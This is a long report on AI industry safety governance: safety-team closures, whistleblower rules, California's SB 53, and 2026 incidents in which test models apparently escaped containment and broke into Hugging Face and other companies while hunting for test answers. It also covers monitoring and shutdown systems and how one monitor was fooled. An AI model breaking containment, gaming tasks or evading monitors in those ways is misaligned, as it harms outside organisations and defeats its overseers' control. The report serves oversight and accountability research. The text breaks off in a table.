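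In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the committee and the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He didn't think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A company looking only for approval would hardly have appointed someone who openly held this view. Christiano wrote that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify. They can't yet judge the committee this way because they don't know how often it has disagreed with the chief executive.

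Formal posts can also change faster than the documents that describe them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and Europe, allows the Head of Preparedness, among others, to propose changes to it. OpenAI's August statement did not name a successor to Scandinaro in that post.

Formal authority also depends on whether staff feel able to use it. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had violated policies on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to Korbak, the company told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He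 said that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no more details. The public evidence is not enough to determine who is right. But employees who are unsure what they may tell an outside evaluator will probably tell it less.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

These conflicts began before anyone had written a safety framework. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, both co-authors of the original model card paper, led Google's Ethical AI research team. In December 2020 Google asked Gebru to withdraw a paper about the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google staff from it. She replied with conditions for staying. Google treated her reply as a resignation, but she said the company had fired her. Google fired Mitchell the following February, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. It put the team under another executive, Marian Croak, who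 said that spring that Google would double its AI ethics research staff to 200. The team survived the loss of its leaders, but Google's treatment of the paper gave researchers reason to doubt that they could publish criticism of its products.

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply the company's principles. It had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven, and in March 2023 Microsoft laid off the rest. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported that after the reorganisation an executive had told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly.

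Microsoft closed a team that helped designers apply its responsible AI rules, but kept the Office of Responsible AI, which sets those rules for the whole company. In May 2023 it said that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time. That total doesn't show whether other staff made up for the loss of the team's help, especially since most of them also had other duties.

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most of the staff moved to its generative AI product group and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI across the company. The new arrangement was close to the embedded model and could have brought safety advice closer to the products. It also put most of the specialists in a group whose main purpose was to ship generative AI.

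Google DeepMind's safety staff, by contrast, grew. Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan, who helped lead the work, wrote in August 2024 that their team working on the safety of human-level AI had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024, so it had almost doubled in less than two years. The team included a group that tested models for dangerous abilities, so some of the new staff could directly help with release decisions. But in spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. The delay in publishing one may have had nothing to do with the safety team, but it shows that more researchers don't guarantee better disclosure.

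Anthropic has strengthened top-level oversight by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust a new power to request outside reviews. This lets the Trust, which is separate from the product side of the company, obtain evidence but not stop a release.

### What responsible-AI staff told researchers

Interviews can show how safety work succeeds or fails day to day. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues drew on 25 interviews with technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. They found that companies had announced ethical principles, but these had limited influence on practice and results, a pattern known as decoupling.

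The workers described three main obstacles. Product teams cared most about launches, so ethics staff struggled to get attention for work that might delay them. Companies rewarded employees for improving metrics, and ethical benefits were hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also meant that ethics staff lost knowledge and relationships they relied on. Few ethics staff had formal power, so they had to persuade colleagues one at a time and took a personal risk when they raised a problem. The risk was greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds.

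Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). They found that companies often acted in response to outside pressure, such as bad publicity, and that unclear accountability and poorly matched incentives held back responsible-AI work. Practitioners wanted their companies to reward this work and make it part of normal decision-making. A regular place in the release process would give them a say even without a scandal.

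Both samples are small, and people who volunteer to discuss their difficulties may have more than most. Many of the interviewees also worked on problems such as bias, which are harder to measure than a model's success at hacking. Teams that test for severe risks may find it easier to persuade managers who want numbers, and safety frameworks now give their results a formal role that the work of earlier ethics staff seldom had.

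The finding about reorganisations applies particularly to OpenAI. Between May 2024 and July 2026, the company disbanded three teams, replaced or removed the head of Preparedness three times and put its safety teams under a new research executive. Each change could have been sensible, but together they probably made it harder for employees to know whom to warn and who had the power to act. One former employee told Obsolete that they "could never really tell what we had promised" because safety procedures were so compartmentalised.

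### Why companies break up safety teams

Pressure to ship products is the explanation with the best support across companies. It appears in the account of Microsoft's cuts and in Leike's criticism of OpenAI, and it fits Meta's decision to move staff to generative AI. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, gave a similar reason when he put the safety teams under Glaese, writing in a memo seen by WIRED that the company was training models much faster and that release cycles had become much shorter. Faster releases are a fair reason to bring safety staff closer to the engineers, who might otherwise finish before the safety staff begin. But they also make it harder for the company to agree when those staff ask for a delay.

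Departures partly explain when the teams closed. OpenAI disbanded Superalignment and AGI Readiness when their leaders resigned, which suggests that both teams relied heavily on one or two people. But Leike and Brundage left partly because of how OpenAI treated their work, so that treatment also contributed to the closures. Some of the expertise moved to Anthropic, a competitor, which hired Leike, Schulman and Andrea Vallone. Vallone had led research on how ChatGPT responds to users in mental distress.

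The evidence that scarce computing power mattered is strong for Superalignment but weak for the other teams. One of them had seven people promoting a mission, which takes little computing power. TechBriefly (2026) reported that OpenAI had also refused or reduced funding requests for other research outside language models, and that its image and video generation teams were short of resources. This makes it less likely that OpenAI singled out safety research. Still, the 20% pledge should have protected Superalignment from competition for resources, and it apparently didn't.

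OpenAI's planned stock listing can explain only the most recent changes, since Google, Microsoft and Meta were already public companies and OpenAI closed two of its teams in 2024. In summer 2026 OpenAI described its changes as streamlining, and Altman told staff to cut back on "side quests". The heads of safety and ethics then left, but so did the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer. One of Axios' sources called the departures a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. The listing may well have encouraged a broad reorganisation that included safety, but there is little evidence that it gave OpenAI a reason to break up Preparedness in particular. It could as easily have been a reason to keep the team, since investors might have worried about a company that looked careless just after its models had attacked another business.

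## Monitoring and pauses during model development

Safety staff's formal power is mostly over launches. That power didn't help in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, because the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The break-in led OpenAI to apply much stricter safeguards during training and testing. Other companies found similar problems in their own tests.

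### Why unfinished models can be dangerous

Earlier safeguards mostly took effect at release. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, required adequate protections before deploying a model at the "High" level of risk, but required protections during development only at the higher "Critical" level. This was reasonable while an unfinished model could do little except write text. But by 2026, companies were training models to run programs and use software tools for hours at a time. They did this through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well.

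An unfinished model can be riskier than the version customers eventually get. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that such a model may not have completed its safety training, and that testers may be running it with some safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that cybersecurity tests favour persistence and finding ways around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times, so even rare misbehaviour is likely to occur.

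Staff use of a new model carries its own risks, because employees often give the model access to valuable systems. In July, OpenAI said it had paused staff use of a new model that worked for long periods without supervision. Each of the model's steps could look acceptable even when together they led to a result nobody would have approved, so OpenAI built monitoring that examines whole sequences of actions.

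### The Hugging Face break-in and the first pause

The July break-in happened during tests of hacking ability. Several models got out of an environment meant to keep them offline, shared information through unauthorised channels, and entered Hugging Face's systems, mostly in search of answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with each other. The models rarely gave up on a task that seemed impossible, and some tried increasingly risky methods.

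OpenAI had some warning in late May, when one of its teams saw models communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant this was, so the company fixed the weaknesses it knew about and restarted the tests. Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm three days later, nearly eight weeks after the first signs, and the company disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Better monitoring might have shortened that delay, but part of the problem was that what the team had seen didn't reach the people who needed to know.

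OpenAI quickly stopped research jobs in which its most capable models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed each type of job before letting it restart. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It was delaying its largest planned RL run while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and the model's behaviour, and it gave no start date for the large run.

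Besides the break-in, OpenAI gave one other cause, its finding on 7 August that GPT-6 Astra, which had no part in the break-in, might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this was perhaps the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model because of cyber risks. The break-in clearly caused the July stoppages, which came before the finding, and Astra's rating explains why its training had to meet the strictest security rules. Either the break-in or the finding could have caused the two-week pause.

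### The second pause

On 20 September another OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during a training task and questioned an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the job ran for about two and a half more hours until someone stopped it by hand.

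OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools, until 1 October. It decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run instead.

The incident was an early test of the August reforms, and the results were mixed. OpenAI noticed the problem in minutes, where it had previously taken weeks, but it did much worse at stopping the job. Under the August rules, staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. If that rule applied, as it seems it should have, they took about five times too long. The new barriers also failed, although OpenAI had spent the previous two months strengthening them.

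### OpenAI's current rules

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages. A detailed account in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) says that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage:

1. During research, the model trains and takes tests in isolated environments without live internet access. OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring here, because it doesn't yet trust alignment training alone to prevent harm.
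2. Staff then use the model for real work, in which it can reach the internet, internal messages, source code and company infrastructure. Before this stage OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it. It also adds the filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public version will have.
3. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. After release it also searches for misuse across accounts.

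Moving a model from research to use by staff once attracted little public attention, but OpenAI now describes it as a major change in risk. A mistake at that point could affect the company's own systems before any customer has seen the model. Reviews of this step are still internal. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

OpenAI monitors far more of its work than it did before the break-in. Previously, it concentrated on staff use and its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor every training job or test in which a model used tools. In August it extended monitoring to all RL training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. By November it was monitoring all research and staff use of its most capable models. Detectors check a model's internal activity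 as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems. These examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards.

In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model's work took roughly 20% as much computing as running the model. If running models kept 1,000 chips busy, monitoring them would take the equivalent of about 200 more. The figure varies a lot between jobs and applies only to the computing used for monitored work. If the rate stayed about the same, the total computing used for monitoring must have risen as OpenAI monitored more work.

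OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The August targets allowed up to 30 minutes for an alert to go out after the system detected something suspicious, and up to 30 more for staff to judge it, so a model might act for an hour before the 35 seconds began. OpenAI has since made some halts automatic, including when the monitoring detects that a training job has reached the internet. Control Room also works even if researchers haven't built a stop function into their own programs, and model output stops if Control Room itself fails. That should make a repeat of September's failed shutdown less likely.

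On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI also argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any RL run on a leading model. Ideally these would be full safety cases, covering technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of earlier incidents. But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", said it was still writing the framework for them, and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It had adopted the goal and some early guidelines, a weaker commitment than a fixed standard that a training run could fail.

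### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. In August it found a fourth, in records that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In all four cases a testing partner's environment had internet access by mistake, although the instructions told Claude that it had none.

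Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it published a fuller assessment and partly withdrew that explanation. The mistaken setup had made the incidents possible, but the models had also pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. In a simulated version of the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

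Anthropic had slowed parts of its work before any of this became public. By spring it was producing RL tasks faster than it could check them, and some of the tasks rewarded cheating. In April it stopped changing its main set of tasks for roughly a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. So a company can make expensive changes without a public scandal forcing it to, although these changes did not cover the outside test environments where the later incidents were discovered.

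| Pause in 2026 | What stopped | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its main RL tasks | About a month | Each repaired task had to pass a new review |
| Anthropic, after the July disclosures | Outside cyber tests, some internal ones, and higher-risk RL tasks | Several weeks for the RL tasks | New monitoring, with some tasks still paused at the end of August |
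| OpenAI, announced in August | RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger containment and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, September | Training and tests of its most capable models, and their use with tools | 11 days | Confirmed repairs and further attacks on its own defences |

Anthropic's summer pauses were narrower than OpenAI's, stopping particular tests and training tasks rather than RL on whole models. Anthropic cited them as examples of how a company can put safety before speed in its own decisions, but argued that slowing the whole field requires coordination between companies and governments that outsiders can verify. It also stressed that its own security had not contributed to the July incidents, and that the models had never tried to do anything beyond the exercises they were given.

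These are good reasons to repair the test environments first, but less convincing reasons to continue most other training, because Anthropic's later assessment found faults in the models themselves. Anthropic cited the difficulty of detecting such faults as one reason to slow the field as a whole. It later delayed training its next model.

### Google and Meta

Google and Meta also had incidents. CNN reported in August 2026, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, that Meta had confirmed a similar case. The Indian Express reported in September that Gemini had hacked three companies. Much less is public about what either company then changed, so it is hard to tell whether the incidents affected how they train and test models. METR reviewed both companies' internal AI agents before these incidents became public.

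### Who can check the changes

Most of what the public knows about the new rules comes from the companies. Outsiders can't measure how much of OpenAI's work its monitoring covers or how long a shutdown takes, but they have had more chance to examine the incidents. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published their own report on the Hugging Face break-in. In October they announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. That finding is evidence of their independence, since OpenAI would presumably have preferred them to find fewer problems.

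Anthropic agreed to give METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allowed employees to share confidential information with METR. The first agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides must consent to extend it. This access is generous but covers only one investigation. Nobody outside either company has a standing right to check that the controls are still running a year later.

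Disclosure has improved, though it can be slow. OpenAI now lets any employee propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement over whether to publish. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents. TechSpot reports that Australian authorities did not hear about a June breach of a government statistics site until September. OpenAI may not have known about the breach much earlier, because it was still reviewing old records.

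### What could weaken the new safeguards

The offline rule took effect with the October restart, so it has had little time to weaken. OpenAI justified it by citing the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), OpenAI plans to keep the restriction until it believes its safeguards are good enough. An open-ended rule is sensible, but OpenAI decides when to lift it and has a commercial reason to do so, because it sells models that search the web and training on the real web might improve them.

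Safety practices can also weaken as people get used to a risk. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) says that a year earlier the company would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access had since become routine and made its developers more productive. Anthropic says better safeguards have made failures less likely. Even so, within a year the company had greatly loosened a limit that made work harder.

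Staff can come to take alerts less seriously in the same way. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed real faults in training tasks as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in use for longer. At OpenAI, staff who stop a costly job over a false alarm may hesitate to stop the next one. Automatic halts remove some of this pressure, but someone still chooses how sensitive they are.

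Monitoring may also become less effective as models improve. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on records of its incidents, those that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. One kind that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards missed the most serious case, because it treated the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated as true. OpenAI also monitors written reasoning. Its detectors of activity inside the model might catch what the text doesn't show, but they would have to keep working on models quite different from today's.

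Cost and competition could do the most damage because they affect every safeguard at once. A company under pressure could save computing power by monitoring fewer jobs, and outsiders would probably not notice. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI said its pause had hurt it competitively. It wants developers to agree on capability limits and to prove that their safeguards work before passing each one, starting with how well people can monitor the model. It left open where the first limit should be and what would count as passing.

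SB 53 could make OpenAI's new safeguards for training harder to drop quietly. In August, OpenAI promised to add them to its Preparedness Framework. If it also put them in the framework it must follow under SB 53, it would have to justify any material changes to them. That duty would not cover safeguards that appeared only in a blog post.

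## Protection for employees who raise concerns

If OpenAI began monitoring fewer of its training jobs, its staff would notice first, and outsiders might never find out unless an employee spoke up. The public has learned of several weakened safety practices from employees. US Senator Grassley (2024) cited employees who told the Washington Post that OpenAI had "squeezed" the safety testing of GPT-4o to meet its launch date. Companies rarely disclose this kind of problem in a system card. Staff reports can also help a company's leaders. OpenAI might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in if its leaders had understood what one of its teams saw in May 2026.

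Suppose a tester learns that her company has dropped a test that its safety framework requires. She needs to be able to tell someone who didn't make the decision, such as a board committee or an outside hotline. The company must not punish her for it by firing her or quietly leaving her out of meetings. If the company's leaders are responsible, she needs a way to report the problem to a regulator. She also needs a reply so she can tell whether the company fixed the problem or ignored her report. The Future of Life Institute, which rates companies' whistleblowing policies for its AI Safety Index, expects companies to acknowledge a report within seven days and give an update on the investigation within three months. It also expects them to watch for retaliation for at least a year after the investigation ends.

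### OpenAI's exit agreements

A contract can silence people even where a good reporting channel exists. On 17 May 2024, the news site Vox described the papers that OpenAI gave to departing employees. According to the passage quoted by Willison (2024), the agreement banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even admitting that the agreement existed would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

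Because agreements to stay silent were themselves secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether a safety researcher who left without comment was content or had signed one.

Sam Altman apologised the next day, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published leaked documents. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed some of the provisions, and that some departing staff had only a week to decide. Altman's signature makes his account harder to accept, though he may not have read or remembered the clause. In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, stated in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, according to Fortune (2025).

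Vox also reported that OpenAI made another threat to a former employee who refused the first agreement, telling him that he could not take part in future share sales unless he signed. OpenAI was a private company, so its staff relied on such sales to turn their shares into money. The company could therefore keep its promise never to cancel equity and still make that equity very hard to sell. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change.

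On 23 May, six days after the first story, OpenAI wrote to its former employees. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company promised not to cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It also said it would remove the ban on criticism from those papers and release former staff from existing bans "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", that is, unless OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg reported that this freed most former employees but gave no number.

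The agreements may also have restricted what staff could tell the authorities. In a letter of 1 July to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, one or more whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had required employees to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024) reports that the agreements also allegedly made staff give up any government reward for reporting wrongdoing. If these allegations are true, the terms were probably worse for safety than the ban on criticism, because a regulator can investigate a confidential report that would be too sensitive to publish. Grassley asked OpenAI for its revised agreements and for the number of times employees had sought permission to talk to federal authorities.

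### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven came from OpenAI, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously, which is consistent with the fear of retaliation described in the letter.

They argued that companies know a great deal about the dangers of their models and have little duty to share it. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't solve this, because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. They asked companies to accept four principles:

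- Don't forbid or punish criticism about risks, including by interfering with vested equity.
- Set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation.
- Let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

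A company can meet much of the first principle by dropping non-disparagement clauses from its severance agreements, as Anthropic publicly did in July 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute. The last principle is much harder for companies to accept. The signatories wanted staff to be free to go public until they had an adequate anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and agreed that staff should try that process first once it existed. They didn't say who would judge whether a process was adequate, and a company is likely to be satisfied with its own process well before a worried employee is. Companies can also fairly object that a leaked account of a model's dangerous abilities could help an attacker.

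### Company policies in 2026

By June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were the only two of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index with a public whistleblowing policy. The institute scored all nine from 0 to 10 on 29 points, using published documents and its company survey. The averages for five of them were:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to report, and who can use them | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
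| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on the system itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Concerns specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The other four companies scored 0.5 or less. The differences between the top three are too small to matter, and much of Google's score comes from survey answers about a policy that outsiders can't read. The scores on individual points are more useful than the totals. Anthropic scored 10 for letting an anonymous reporter and the investigators write to each other securely, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI scored zero. Only OpenAI got any credit for acknowledging reports within seven days.

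Anthropic's public policy on raising concerns covers violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026 Anthropic added more ways to report and let staff ask informally whether something might be a violation. That same month it dropped its unilateral pause commitment, which was the most important promise that staff could have reported it for breaking.

OpenAI's survey answers show two gaps. OpenAI did not list former employees among the people its policy protects from retaliation, which is odd given the events of 2024. It also did not select "discrepancies between public claims and internal practices" as a concern the policy explicitly covers, though a tester might notice such a discrepancy when reading a system card. OpenAI said its confidentiality clauses could limit what staff disclose publicly but not what they tell managers or regulators. It now uses non-disparagement terms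 only in mutual agreements.

The institute's reviewers criticised Meta most sharply. They thought its policy reasonable on paper but "undermined by active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement". Meta is enforcing the agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook who wrote the memoir *Careless People*. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, and she faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Her lawyer said in 2026 that he couldn't promote the book either. Meta argues in the arbitration that she violated an agreement she signed when she left.

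An AI researcher at Meta could reasonably conclude that the company pursues its critics, even though Meta may be right about the contract and Wynn-Williams did not work on AI safety. Meta scored zero on whether it states explicitly that such agreements can't prevent reports about safety. It told the institute that it was developing a confidential route for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its AI framework. Those reports would go to a governance group, the director of alignment and risk, and the Chief AI Officer, who may well have a stake in the launch an employee is complaining about.

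### What California's SB 53 protects

California already protected employees who reported suspected law-breaking to the authorities. SB 53 made it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own safety framework or mislead the public about catastrophic risks. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee who reports such conduct to the authorities is therefore legally protected.

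For dangers that break no law, SB 53 protects only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The term might cover only a few people on the safety team or, read broadly, anyone who works on information security. These employees can report the danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025). The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come from a single incident of a kind listed in the law, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping human control.

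If a large developer's framework promises six weeks for a test and the developer cuts it to four days, any employee can report the breach. If the framework doesn't specify a length, only a covered employee is protected for reporting the cut, and only if she has reasonable cause to believe that the shorter test leaves a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. In either case, SB 53 does not protect her for telling a newspaper, which is how the public learned about the testing of GPT-4o.

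Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. The person who files a report gets monthly updates, and officers and directors not implicated in it get quarterly summaries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Covered employees may use the channel if they act in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. An employee with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could use the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if a manager identified and punished them.

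California's AI safety law does not protect contractors or outside evaluators, although companies rely on both for red-teaming. Early drafts covered contractors and board members. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* traces the narrower wording to amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had worried about bad publicity and the loss of trade secrets. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, would not say who took part in the negotiations.

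A covered employee can report a danger of catastrophe before anyone is hurt, so the Public Press goes too far when it concludes that the law protects nobody before harm occurs. Its criticism is sounder for smaller disasters, because an employee who foresaw 40 deaths but no violation of the law would have no protection. New York relies on an older state law that covers any "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" and sets no minimum number of victims.

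SB 53 doesn't mention threats to equity either, but it forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. An agreement like OpenAI's could therefore no longer lawfully keep them from going to the Attorney General, though it could still keep them from criticising the company in public.

Lawyers disagree about the penalties for retaliation under SB 53. Greenberg Traurig mentions fines of up to $1 million, but the Institute for Law & AI thinks that figure applies to other parts of the law and that the maximum for retaliation is $10,000 per violation. The smaller fine would be negligible for a company with revenue above $500 million. Such a company might worry more about a lawsuit from the employee, though Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts long disputes over what the employee could win.

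### Why these protections grew while others shrank

OpenAI and Anthropic improved their protection for staff over roughly the same period in which they gave some outside testers only days to do their work and Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. The main reason is probably that protecting staff interferes less with launches. Deleting a clause or opening a hotline doesn't delay a launch, and a reporting channel could do so only when someone uses it to argue that a launch should wait.

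The abuse was also unusually easy to prove, because the terms were written in a leaked contract that executives had signed. By contrast, people still dispute whether OpenAI's testing got worse in 2025 or only got shorter.

Employees had bargaining power too. OpenAI's safety researchers could find work at competitors, and several did. The threat to equity also affected colleagues who had no interest in safety but cared about their savings. Bloomberg reports that employees had been raising concerns before the reversal, which fits this explanation, although OpenAI never said it feared losing people. The law can't explain the changes of 2024, but it may explain some later ones. OpenAI updated its policy in January 2026, the month SB 53 took effect, and Anthropic followed in February.

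A simple version of this explanation doesn't easily fit Meta's case, because Meta enforced its agreement even though it was just as easy to document. The difference may be that Meta was in dispute with one person who had already left, whereas OpenAI's terms could affect all of its current staff.

### Missing evidence on whether the channels work

All nine companies in the Index scored zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work, for monitoring retaliation after an investigation, and for having the system certified by an outsider. Some may do these things privately, but the public doesn't know how many safety concerns employees have reported, how many the companies upheld, or what happened to the people who reported them. Confidentiality is a weak excuse for withholding this information, since the institute notes that companies such as Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish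 whistleblowing statistics every year.

Even those numbers would be hard to interpret, because a company with few reports may have few problems or staff who are afraid to report them. An anonymous survey would help show which. The institute's standard for good practice is that at least 70% of staff agree they can raise safety concerns without fear, but the institute cites no such survey from any of the nine companies.

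The cases that become public are mostly disputes over firings. In January 2026 OpenAI, citing sexual discrimination, dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature, and in October it fired the three safety researchers. Outsiders can't determine the real reasons. These disputes also don't show how often a concern gets a fair hearing, because problems that a company fixes quietly don't make the news.

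California's Attorney General must begin publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The summaries will presumably leave out concerns that employees raise only inside their companies.

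## Limits on military use

Limits on military use are unusually hard to enforce because they govern what a customer does with a model, not what the company itself does. Once a model is running on a military network, the company that made it may see almost nothing of how it is used, so its employees may not know about violations they could otherwise report.

### How a use restriction works

A company's published policy sets the limits on use for customers in general, and a contract can tighten or loosen those limits for one customer. The company can train the model to refuse forbidden uses or add a filter to block them, and it can detect them through monitoring.

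The ordinary version of Anthropic's Claude has all of these protections, and they can interfere with government work. In 2025 the model refused some requests from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has much less protection. Its monitoring software gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't block anything. Anthropic also can't read the Pentagon's requests, and it can't change a model or switch it off after delivery. The court called the limits on the Pentagon's use "purely contractual".

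If an officer had used Claude Gov to sort through Americans' location records, the model's training might have led it to refuse, but Anthropic would not have known either way. The contract still gave the Pentagon's own lawyers a reason to object, and it would have given Anthropic grounds to complain if someone had leaked the story.

### Three broad bans

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In response, Google decided not to renew its contract, and in June it published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons. It left itself free to work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

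Google, OpenAI and Meta all gave up or loosened their bans within 13 months:

| Company and date | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
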